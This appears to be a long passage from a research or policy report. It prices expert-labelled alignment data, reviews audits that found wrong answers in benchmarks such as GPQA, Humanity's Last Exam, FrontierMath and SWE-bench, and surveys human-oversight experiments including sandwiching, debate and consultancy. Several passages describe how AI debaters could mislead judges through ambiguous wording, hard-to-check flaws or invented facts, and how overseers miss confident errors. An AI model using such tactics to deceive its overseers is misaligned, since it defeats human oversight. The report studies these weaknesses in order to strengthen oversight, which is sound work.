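The original budget is almost twice the Alignment Project's £27 million fund (about $36 million). The entire fund would buy about 56,000 items, leaving nothing for research. At oncologists' rates, the full 100,000 items would cost roughly nine times the fund. Even the cheapest version would take more than a quarter of it.

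Asking for fewer items would cut the total cost more than any saving on pay. Having three physicians grade each of 1,000 cases, at half an hour per grading, would take 1,500 hours. Hired through a vendor and paid $100 an hour, the physicians would cost about $231,000, less than half of an average Alignment Project grant. With the same vendor share and failure rate, having three experts each spend 2.5 hours on each of 10,000 harder tasks would cost about $19 million. A government could run the first project as a pilot without a new budget line, but the second would compete for funding with the rest of its alignment research.

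### What the budget leaves out

Multiplying hours by wages usually underestimates the cost. Kandpal and Raffel used this method to estimate that writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, assuming that the writers typed continuously at 30 words a minute and earned $3.85 an hour. The publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing, nearly 400 times as much. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately made a low estimate. The budget above allows for checking and failure, but it still covers only the time experts spend on the items.

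The cost of an expert judgment includes writing the instructions and checking whether people understand them. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues wrote two sets of guidelines and made an instructional video for labeling 1,000 sentences from restaurant reviews. Two of their student annotators still misread the task. Instructions for judging a safety assessment would be much harder to write.

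Much of the experts' time may also go into work that never appears in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues' two legal experts worked 98 hours in total. They spent 38 hours writing examples and checking the dataset, 30 reviewing queries for a preliminary study, and 30 testing the AI grader and a simulated user. The whole project cost only $2,030, but a budget for just the 38 hours would have run out well before the end.

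Software can cost more than the experts. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a working copy of a website and about $300,000 for a close copy of a complex product such as Slack. If 300 tasks share the Slack copy, it adds $1,000 to each. A public programme could avoid this cost by choosing short written cases, such as medical ones, that don't need such software.

Management is the hardest item to price. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said managing experts and checking quality was harder than finding them. The founder of one environment company said this was what limited its revenue. The original budget implies about 417,000 hours of expert work, including the rejected items, nearly 300 times the 1,400 hours that *ORCA* took. A government that recruited the experts itself would save the vendor's $22 million but would have to build an organisation to manage them, which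 Mercor already has.

Some items will also need replacing. If a quarter went out of date each year, replacing them would cost $16 million a year, nearly half of the Alignment Project's whole fund.

### The cost of oversight sessions

Experiments in which people oversee AI systems need their own budget, because researchers pay for them by the session. The price of a session depends mainly on who takes part. Donhauser and colleagues paid people on Prolific £9 an hour, in line with the platform's recommendations. At that rate, an hour with a retired schoolteacher costs about $12 before fees, while an hour with a physician who earns $100 through a vendor costs about $154. A thousand one-hour sessions would cost about $12,000 with schoolteachers and $154,000 with physicians. The number of sessions needed depends on how large an effect the researchers expect.

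Earlier debate experiments also paid people to argue. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), researchers tested the most promising of 112 applicants and kept 14 as writers. The writers produced arguments for about 14 questions on each passage, and five other people judged each question. A writer earned $18 per passage plus an average bonus of $7.43. Each time a judge chose a writer's argument, the writer received 10 cents if the answer it supported was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because arguing for a wrong answer is harder. Bonuses ranged from $2.90 to $15.30, so the researchers could not have known the total cost in advance.

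AI systems can now do the arguing, which removes that expense, but judges may need bonuses too. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), people who answered questions about recent papers earned $50 to $100 an hour, based on their own estimates of the time they spent. Those who got at least 80 percent right received double the basic payment for each correct answer. Without such an incentive, researchers can't easily tell whether an oversight method failed or the participants weren't trying.

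The materials for these experiments can cost much less than the sessions. *QuALITY* (2021), whose questions about long passages are still used in oversight research, spent $2.10 a question on writers, including fees. The questions were cheap because the answers were in the text and the writers needed skill but not specialist knowledge.

### Paying for the right to publish

Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that a task costs four to five times as much if the buyer wants to be its only customer. The simplest explanation is that an exclusive deal means the vendor can't sell the task to other laboratories. Publishing a task also ends those sales, since no laboratory will pay for a task it can download. A government that wants to publish tasks from a vendor's catalogue should therefore expect to pay close to the exclusive price.

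If a non-exclusive copy of a task costs $500, the right to publish it might cost $2,000 to $2,500, so 100,000 tasks might cost $200 million to $250 million. The government might pay less than a laboratory, because part of the exclusive price may reflect what laboratories will pay to keep tasks from competitors, which the government doesn't need to do.

The $641 in the worked budget should not be multiplied in the same way. One buyer is already paying for all the expert time and the vendor's full share, so the vendor does not need later sales to cover its costs. Commissioning new tasks with publication agreed in advance should therefore cost much less than buying out a vendor's existing ones.

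Older tasks may be an exception. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a laboratory might drop a task once its model succeeds about 70 percent of the time. A vendor loses little by publishing tasks its customers no longer use, so a government might buy them cheaply. They would make poor tests of current models, which may have trained on them, but a model that is right 70 percent of the time still makes enough mistakes for researchers to study whether people notice them.

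## How the quality of expert labels is checked, and how often it fails

A funder that pays $641 for a hard task with a trusted answer needs to know how reliable that answer is. Projects use a few standard checks, and each misses some bad labels. Several well-known AI tests went through expert review before release, but a large share of their items turned out to be wrong or unusable.

### The standard checks

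Most projects first screen applicants by asking for a degree or a licence and giving them a trial task. This keeps out people who don't know the subject, but a physician who takes care over a trial task may rush through her two-hundredth treatment plan, and her licence doesn't prove that she has treated many bleeding ulcers.

A project can mix in hidden questions whose answers it already knows to catch graders who rush. A handful of these won't reliably separate good graders from poor ones. Suppose a project hides 10 among a grader's cases and keeps everyone who gets at least 8 right. A good grader, who is right 90 percent of the time, passes with probability 0.93, but a poor one, who is right 70 percent of the time, still passes with probability 0.38. With 40 hidden questions and a pass mark of 33, the probabilities become 0.96 and 0.06, but the project is paying for 40 answers it already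 had. Hidden questions also need settled answers, so they are little help in testing a grader's judgment where the answer is in doubt.

For those cases, projects use independent repeat labelling. Two or more experts judge the same item without seeing each other's verdicts, and the project measures how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who approve almost everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

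κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random but kept their own overall approval rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two physicians each judge whether 100 treatment plans are safe.

| | Second physician says safe | Second physician says unsafe |
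|---|---|---|
| First physician says safe | 85 | 5 |
| First physician says unsafe | 5 | 5 |

Two physicians agree on 90 of 100 plans, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Each calls 90 percent of the plans safe, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which plans are unsafe, since the physicians agree on only 5 of the 15 plans that at least one of them calls unsafe.

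Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If both physicians had called the same 45 plans safe and the same 45 unsafe, and had disagreed on the other 10, with each calling five of them safe, they would still have agreed on 90 plans, but kappa would have been 0.80. A kappa from a dataset of mostly safe plans is therefore hard to compare with one from a balanced dataset. No agreement statistic can detect a mistake that both raters make.

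In expert review, a senior expert reads a finished answer and accepts, corrects or rejects it. This is quick, but a reviewer who starts from an existing answer may not notice that a different one was possible. Blind solving avoids this problem by having a second expert work on the question without seeing the answer. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task no model ever completes may be impossible, unless another annotator has solved it blind. Blind solving costs about as much as answering the question the first time. If the second expert reaches a different answer, someone still has to find out whether the error is in the question, the official answer or the second expert's answer.

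### How GPQA combined the checks

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers use in oversight experiments, went through most of these checks. David Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2023, hired people who held or were studying for doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry. One specialist wrote each four-option multiple-choice question and explained the answer. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it, then read the explanation and suggested changes. The writer revised the question, and a third specialist tried the new version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried it with full web access but no AI assistants.

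Specialists chose the official answer 65 percent of the time. Non-specialists chose it 34 percent of the time, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing would have matched it 25 percent of the time. If both groups guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, the specialists knew about 53 percent of the answers and the non-specialists about 12 percent.

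This gap between specialists and non-specialists makes GPQA useful for sandwiching, since most specialists can answer questions that capable people with a search engine can't. It is weaker evidence that the official answers are right. Rein and colleagues raised the specialists' score to 74 percent by discounting clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. That is reasonable, though a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could also have persuaded a specialist to admit a mistake. For the remaining 26 percent, the scores alone can't show whether the official answer or the specialist was wrong.

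### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues did not expect human reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Many answers to questions at this level take far longer to verify.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later compared the exam's official answers with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it concluded that about 29 percent of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers, and it released a smaller set that it had vetted. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions with one of its own agents and some independent specialists, and that published papers directly contradicted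 about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on how one interpreted the evidence.

Ríos traces the errors to the organisers' rule of accepting only questions that leading AI models got wrong. Such a rule can greatly raise the error rate. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong official answer. If the models solve 80 percent of the 950 sound questions, the other 190 are accepted. Nearly all the faulty questions are accepted too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent, or 50 out of 240. If the models solved 95 percent of the sound questions, it would be about 51 percent.

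Building a set of hard alignment tasks by keeping the ones that models get wrong can also select for tasks with wrong expert labels, because a model's correct answer to such a task is marked as an error. In a sandwiching experiment, a wrong label would count a non-expert's correct verdict as a mistake and make the oversight method look worse than it is.

Phan and colleagues' estimate is lower than FutureHouse's. They put expert disagreement at 15.4 percent across the exam and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. But the 18 percent figure rises to 25 percent if a question counts as disputed when just one expert dissents, so much of the gap may come from how each team defined an error. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing what its agent could do, and an agent can misread a paper.

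*HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the exam's faults by whether they occur in the question, the answer or the worked solution. A question may omit a condition the solver needs, an answer may be incomplete, and a solution may contain a subtle error in reasoning even when the final answer is right. Faulty solutions matter most for a dataset that includes experts' written reasons, because agreement statistics and blind solving usually compare only final answers. A physician can correctly delay the blood thinner for the wrong reason, and a model trained on her explanation would learn the mistake.

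### Two audits in mathematics and programming

Errors can be common even in mathematics, where experts can usually prove which answer is right. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that typically take a researcher in the field several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it released a corrected version after addressing errors in 42 percent of them.

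The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350. Errors affected 19 of the 50 hardest problems (38 percent) and 128 of the other 300 (43 percent), so extreme difficulty doesn't explain them. Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems, to keep the rest out of training data. Few outside mathematicians could therefore have spotted a mistake, which may have helped the errors last. FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were available to outsiders. The owner of a held-out set loses most of that free correction and has to pay for independent checking instead.

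In programming, automatic graders had flaws even after people had reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade the fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, with at least six engineers checking each. The review found serious faults in 59.4 percent of those checked. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another case, the description covered one bug but the tests checked fixes for three.

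The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, which one would expect to be faulty more often than the rest. These faulty problems number 82, or about 16 percent of the full set. The true rate for the full set is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning drew on the project's release notes to work out a requirement missing from the description. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. A model that passes an impossible item has probably seen the solution, so such items can serve as a check for leaked answers.

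OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the total), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent. The reviewers examined only the flagged tasks, so any faults the filter missed remain undetected.

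The engineers formed their own judgments before they saw the AI system's analysis, which made it harder to simply defer to it. The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that were too easy to pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 percent. Those tests reward incomplete work, so an audit by the agents alone would have missed many of the faults that matter most for training.

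### Why quality falls as a project grows

The lead researcher on a small project can read every disputed label and correct an unclear instruction the same day. If she can settle 20 disputes a day and a fifth of cases are disputed, 1,000 cases would take her 10 working days, but 100,000 would take 1,000 working days, or about four years. A large project has to hand the disputes to other reviewers, who will interpret the instructions in slightly different ways and need checking themselves. Barber and Denain's interviewees found this management problem harder than recruiting. One researcher told them that it isn't easy to find people who can oversee the work, and that payment alone doesn't keep contractors motivated.

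The same researcher worried that contractors might be using language models to answer, which would defeat several quality checks at once. Two physicians who paste a case into the same chatbot will tend to agree, so kappa rises even though less human judgment went into the labels. They will also do well on hidden questions, because a chatbot is most likely to be right where the answer is widely accepted. Even a blind solver may be passing along the chatbot's answer. A dataset meant to reveal where models go wrong would then have the models' own mistakes in its answer key.

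To detect contractors who copy answers from AI models, a project could include cases that leading models confidently get wrong and for which physicians have settled the answer. A contractor who keeps giving the models' wrong answer is probably copying it, or at least shares the mistake. The project would have to keep replacing these cases as models improve. Supervised sessions are more reliable, but they bring back the cost of managing people and are hard to arrange for specialists who work at home in their spare hours.

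### When competent experts disagree

All these checks work best when a right answer exists and someone can eventually establish it. Three physicians could read the ulcer case carefully and disagree without any of them making an obvious error: two might restart the blood thinner after one week, and the third after two weeks. The 20 percent of FutureHouse's questions that depended on interpretation probably involved this kind of disagreement.

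A majority vote gives one answer, which is convenient for training. If each of the three physicians is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But voting amplifies whichever tendency is more common. On a misleading case where each physician is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35 percent of the time. The result can also depend on who is on the panel, since cardiologists, who see the strokes, may be more inclined to restart early than the specialists who treat the bleeding.

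Dropping disputed items, as one project labelling counselling conversations did with 41 percent of its items, makes labellers look more reliable at the task than they are. It also removes many of the cases most useful for studying hard judgments.

Keeping every verdict with its reason preserves more information. The reasons may show that the physicians disagree about how fast ulcers heal, which research could settle, or that the case left out which blood thinner the man takes, which the case writer can fix. They may also show a disagreement about values, such as whether a stroke is worse than a second bleed. A developer can still train the reward model on the split by teaching it that about two-thirds of physicians prefer one week. That fraction is crude because it comes from a panel of three. If 90 percent of all physicians agreed on a case, a random panel of that size would still split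 27 percent of the time. Writing reasons also takes expert time, and a careless user of the data can pick whichever verdict suits an argument.

The other option is to wait for evidence. A clinical trial comparing restart dates would be better evidence than any vote because its result wouldn't depend on the panel, but most disputed cases never get a trial. Waiting works better for predictions. Experts who disagree about whether a training method will still work on the next generation of models may find out within months. Evidence can also overturn an answer that everyone accepted, and *HLE-Verified* has a category for problems that later theoretical results invalidated.

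Minority verdicts can't be recovered from a corpus that stores only the majority answer. A corpus that keeps every verdict can still include a majority answer for convenience, and later evidence can be added. Test questions that need a single right answer should come from cases that evidence has settled, even though this leaves out some of the most difficult ones.

### What a public corpus would have to publish

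A research group that downloads 10,000 graded cases can't repeat the checks, so it needs to see their results. A government should require at least the following:

- each expert's verdict and reason from before any discussion, with the expert's specialty and training but not their name
- the full table of agreements and disagreements behind each kappa, broken down by type of case
- the number of hidden questions, the pass mark, how many graders failed, and whether the project kept their labels
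- the share of items that a second expert solved blind, including the failed attempts
- how many items the project rejected or removed, and why
- the rules on using AI tools and how the project enforced them
- the error rate in a random sample that independent experts checked after the work was finished

An independent audit of a random sample is the most important check and the easiest to do badly. Checking the items that models fail finds more faults per hour, but only a random sample can give the error rate for the whole dataset. If independent experts solve 200 randomly chosen items blind and establish that 40 have faults, the estimated error rate is 20 percent, give or take 5.5 points. At 2.5 hours an item, this would take 500 hours, plus the time to investigate each answer that doesn't match the label. The auditors should not work for the vendor that supplied the data. For held-out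 items, they could work under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate without the questions.

The corpus also needs numbered versions and a record of corrections. Epoch AI reports how many FrontierMath problems it corrected and removed, and keeps the old version available so researchers can tell which scores came from which set. Funding for this work has to continue after data collection ends. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark, when the benchmark had already become a standard measure that developers reported with new models.

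## What experiments with human overseers have shown

Vendors are less likely to supply records of people overseeing AI systems than either of the other two kinds of data a government might buy. Whether these records deserve public money depends on what experiments with human overseers have shown so far, and on whether more experiments would settle anything. A few teams have run such experiments since 2022. Their results conflict, partly because they compared oversight with different alternatives and partly because many of the samples were small.

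### People helped by a chat assistant

The first result, from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, was encouraging. On specialised exam questions, people alone and the assistant alone were each right 57.2 percent of the time, and careful prompting raised the assistant's score to 65.6 percent. People using the assistant reached 75.4 percent. On questions about long stories, people alone scored 48.6 percent, the assistant at best 66.9 percent, and people using the assistant 76.8 percent.

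The gain on exam questions may have come from many participants answering when they knew the answer and copying the assistant when they didn't, which won't work for long. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest this explanation in *Confirmation bias*. They re-analysed the data and found that people were less likely to be right when their conversation with the assistant went beyond one exchange.

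A rough calculation supports them. Each question had four options, so people who knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest would score k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 57.2 percent implies that k is about 0.43. If these people copied the assistant on everything else, and it was right on 57.2 percent of those questions, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76,

which is almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues measured. The calculation assumes that people know which answers they know, and that the assistant does equally well on the questions they don't. For the stories it gives 72 percent, about 5 points too low, so people probably did something more there. Several participants said they asked the assistant for quotes and looked them up in the text.

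Copying helps only while people know things the assistant doesn't. It also doesn't protect against confident mistakes. When participants' combined confidence in an exam answer reached its maximum of 99 percent, the answer was right 81 percent of the time.

### Debate when the judge cannot see the evidence

Debate experiments need debaters who know more than the judge. Researchers first arranged this by letting the debaters read a story while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted.

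Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people as debaters. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 4 percent chance of a difference at least this large (p = 0.04). When AI models argued instead, judges were right 78 percent of the time after debate and 80 percent after consultancy. Judges rated the AI debaters 1.6 out of 5 for answering their opponents' points, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters.

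Better AI debaters changed the result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. By far the most common error in consultancy was the judge's failure to get the important evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. Most errors in debate happened because the debater with the right answer picked poor quotes.

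Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with weak AI models and tried a wider range of tasks. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly when no information was hidden from the judge. The early successes may therefore mostly show that debate is a good way to pass on hidden facts. The retired schoolteacher judging the ulcer case can't rely on quotes from an underlying story, so either debater could invent a fact about blood thinners.

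### When the model is usually right

Consultancy is also easy to beat. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right half the time. In practice, an assistant argues for the answer it prefers, so always agreeing with a good assistant works well. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested whether people could do better than a model that was right 75 percent of the time.

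In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions: two on law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. They scored 55 percent alone and 71 percent after talking to the model, significantly worse than the model's own 75 percent. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which didn't improve their overall accuracy but did help on the questions the model got wrong.

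In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending up to about 20 minutes per question on online research. Everyone saw the model's answer, and half also received a list of points to check, written by the model. Specialists thought the lists were likely to point a careful reader towards the model's mistakes, but people with the list scored 73 percent and people without it 74 percent. Both groups became more confident after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had designed the study to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an 8-point gain, so the lists probably didn't help by that much, though a gain of a point or two is still possible.

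A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, fits this pattern. It found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams usually lost accuracy when the AI was better than the person and gained accuracy when the person was better.

The reason is clearest in the two kinds of mistake an overseer can make. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI grader for teaching videos, the researchers planted errors in the grader's output. Experts caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. Suppose an overseer with those rates reviews yes-or-no answers from a model that is right a share q of the time, and reverses every answer she objects to. She corrects 0.44(1 − q) of the answers and spoils 0.10q. She improves on the model only if

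0.44(1 − q) > 0.10q, or q < 0.81.

With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, this overseer's interventions reduce accuracy by more than 7 points. She might still be useful if a missed error could kill someone, since a second reviewer could check everything she flags. But many experts in *EduPanel* noticed errors and did nothing about them. The experts revised 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right.

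People who check an AI agent's code seem to overlook defects that cause no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people, when the agent's code had such defects, participants often missed them while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed them.

### Debate on disputed and unfamiliar claims

Two later studies tested debate again, without hidden stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancy. When a consultant argued for a false answer and the judge had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49 percent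 of the time. Debate had a clear advantage among judges with mainstream views, but among sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be chance.

Carro and colleagues published their study in October 2026, extending a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It covers 507 human decisions on topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and exascale computers. For each of ten topics, the team wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerns whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or gave up on developing the aircraft.

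Each participant chose a statement and gave a confidence score. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn, and the participant chose again. About half of the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic, for example about whether supersonic aircraft exist. Other participants questioned a single AI consultant, judged a related pair of statements after the debate, or discussed the debate with other people or with two AI models.

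Among the 92 people in the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong answer. Most of the gain came from people who began with the wrong general belief, but their accuracy still reached only 44 percent. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

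The improvement after debate looks real, but the advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more errors to correct. The final scores alone, 57.6 and 48.8 percent, differ by an amount that would arise by chance about a quarter of the time with groups of this size.

Another problem is that on all ten topics, the true general belief in the answer key is that the technology or discovery exists or is making progress, and the false one denies it. A debate that only made people more willing to believe in new technology would therefore raise their scores. Participants couldn't have learned this pattern because each saw only one debate, but including some technologies that don't exist would rule out this explanation for higher scores. Carro and colleagues also list as a limitation that no specialists checked the statements.

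Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 percent before the debate to 58.4 percent after. The corrected p-value for that rise is 1.0, so the study does not establish any transfer. They note that people did about as well on related questions as on the debated ones. But the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse on the related questions to 15 points better, and a 13-point loss would cancel most of the 16-point gain from debate.

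The highest human score came from weighted voting, in which more confident judges counted for more. Carro and colleagues grouped existing judgments into 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate, rather than running a separate voting experiment. The panels' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Most of the gain came from the debate itself, since individual judges in a similar pool were right 61.3 percent of the time afterwards. With only 72 panels, the 65.3 percent figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the study can't show that voting is more accurate than a single judge. Discussing the debate afterwards did not measurably improve accuracy.

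With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be chance. These models answered most questions correctly beforehand, so they had less room to improve than people did. The study is therefore weak evidence that people judge debates better than AI models do.

### How many judgments an experiment needs

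Suppose consultancy judges are right 50 percent of the time and debate judges 60 percent. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (the experiment's power) with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of independent judgments needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Here n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385. Telling 50 percent from 70 percent takes only 91 judgments per condition, but telling it from 55 percent takes about 1,560.

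Carro and colleagues had 80 people in one condition and 92 in the other. They could detect an improvement within the debate group because each person served as their own comparison. To establish the 9-point difference in final scores, they would have needed about 490 people in each group. Their power calculation gave a minimum of 200 people in total, but it assumed a medium-sized effect and a different statistical test.

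The figure of 385 also assumes that judgments are independent, which they rarely are. A careless judge is likely to make errors on many cases, and when ten people read the same debate, one misleading argument can fool them all. The correction for AI graders that share errors also applies to people. If each judge or debate contributes m judgments with correlation ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten people reading each debate and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 385 becomes about 730. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 debate judgments, an average of 8.8 per person. If the correlation within each person were 0.1, those judgments would be as informative as about 250 independent ones.

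### A shared experiment

Even large samples would be hard to combine if every team kept using its own questions and comparisons. The table gives the difference in final accuracy between each method and the alternative researchers tested it against.

| Study | Questions | Method and alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Specialised exams | Person with assistant, against the best-prompted assistant alone | +10 points |
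| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | Human debate, against human consultancy | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | AI debate, against AI consultancy | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | AI debate, against AI consultancy | +10 |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine, Lojban | Person with model, against the model alone | −4 |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine, Lojban | List of points to check, against no list | −1 |
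| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | AI debate, against AI consultancy | +10 |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar technology | AI debate, against AI consultancy | +9 |

Debate between capable AI models beat consultancy by about 10 points in three of these studies. The table does not show whether debate would also beat the assistant that Recchia and colleagues used, which argued for whichever answer it preferred. An experiment comparing the two on the same cases could answer that.

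A public funder could start with 300 cases whose answers specialists have settled, including 150 that the model gets wrong. People would judge each case in four conditions: working alone, seeing the model's answer, seeing the answer with the model's argument for it, and reading a debate. Each person would judge five cases in one condition, and two people would judge each case in each condition, so each condition would have 120 judges and 600 verdicts. Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent takes 385 independent verdicts per condition, or about 580 if verdicts have correlations of 0.1 within judges and within cases, so 600 would be just enough.

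The whole experiment would need 480 judges and 2,400 verdicts. At 15 minutes per verdict and the rates given earlier, the sessions would cost about $7,000 with ordinary participants or $92,000 with physicians. The settled cases would cost more, about $192,000 at $641 each, but later experiments could reuse them.

Researchers should report participants' accuracy separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. They can then calculate how the method would perform with a model of any accuracy, as in the calculation with the *EduPanel* rates. For the wrong answers alone, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Participants who see many wrong answers may also become more suspicious than a real overseer would be, so a smaller group should see errors at a realistic rate.

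Before collecting any data, the team would publish its main comparison, its sample size and its rules for excluding people, a practice called preregistration. With four conditions there are six pairs to compare, and testing all of them at the 5 percent level gives roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false finding. The exclusion rules also need to be set in advance. Bowman and colleagues excluded their two strongest unaided participants. Carro and colleagues kept 507 responses from about 690 recruits, after removing people who failed an attention check or finished very quickly and balancing the groups by prior belief. These choices may be reasonable, but a reader can't easily tell how much the results depend on them. Recchia and colleagues' disappointing results are easier to trust because they preregistered both of their studies.

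Other teams could then test a new method on the same cases and compare their results with the published ones. Their participants might differ from the original ones, so each team should also repeat at least one of the original conditions.

In its agenda for cognitive science, The Alignment Project calls for small trials to improve the design of experiments with human overseers. It cites OpenAI's human studies from 2020, in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous wording or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. The researchers proposed letting debaters cross-examine each other to prevent the ambiguity, but more recent human experiments haven't used this method. The Alignment Project also calls for testing a newer form of debate, designed to deal with the hard-to-find flaws, with people.

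Some theories of oversight also need numbers that only human experiments can supply. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a reviewer who accepts a model's claim only after it passes a series of small checks. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each one is another chance for the reviewer to reject a true claim. A reviewer who does each check correctly 98 percent of the time will complete ten checks without error about 82 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if she does each check correctly 95 percent of the time. The paper's simulations used AI models in place of people, so they don't show which accuracy rate is closer to that of human reviewers.

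### Systems far beyond human ability

Every experiment described here depends on somebody knowing the right answer, but researchers want oversight methods mainly for cases where nobody does. They have to assume that a method that works when specialists can check the results will still work when they can't. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains how that assumption could fail. If the truth and a sophisticated lie are both too difficult for the judge to follow, she may have no reliable way to choose between them.

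Current tasks are also much easier to follow than the ones that worry alignment researchers. Carro and colleagues' participants read at most 600 words of argument about a single fact. The reviewer of a safety assessment would have to read far more and weigh many linked experiments, some of which rely on the same unproven theory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no research on how human reviewers could keep up with the output of automated researchers, and no documented case of a leading laboratory using methods like debate in production.

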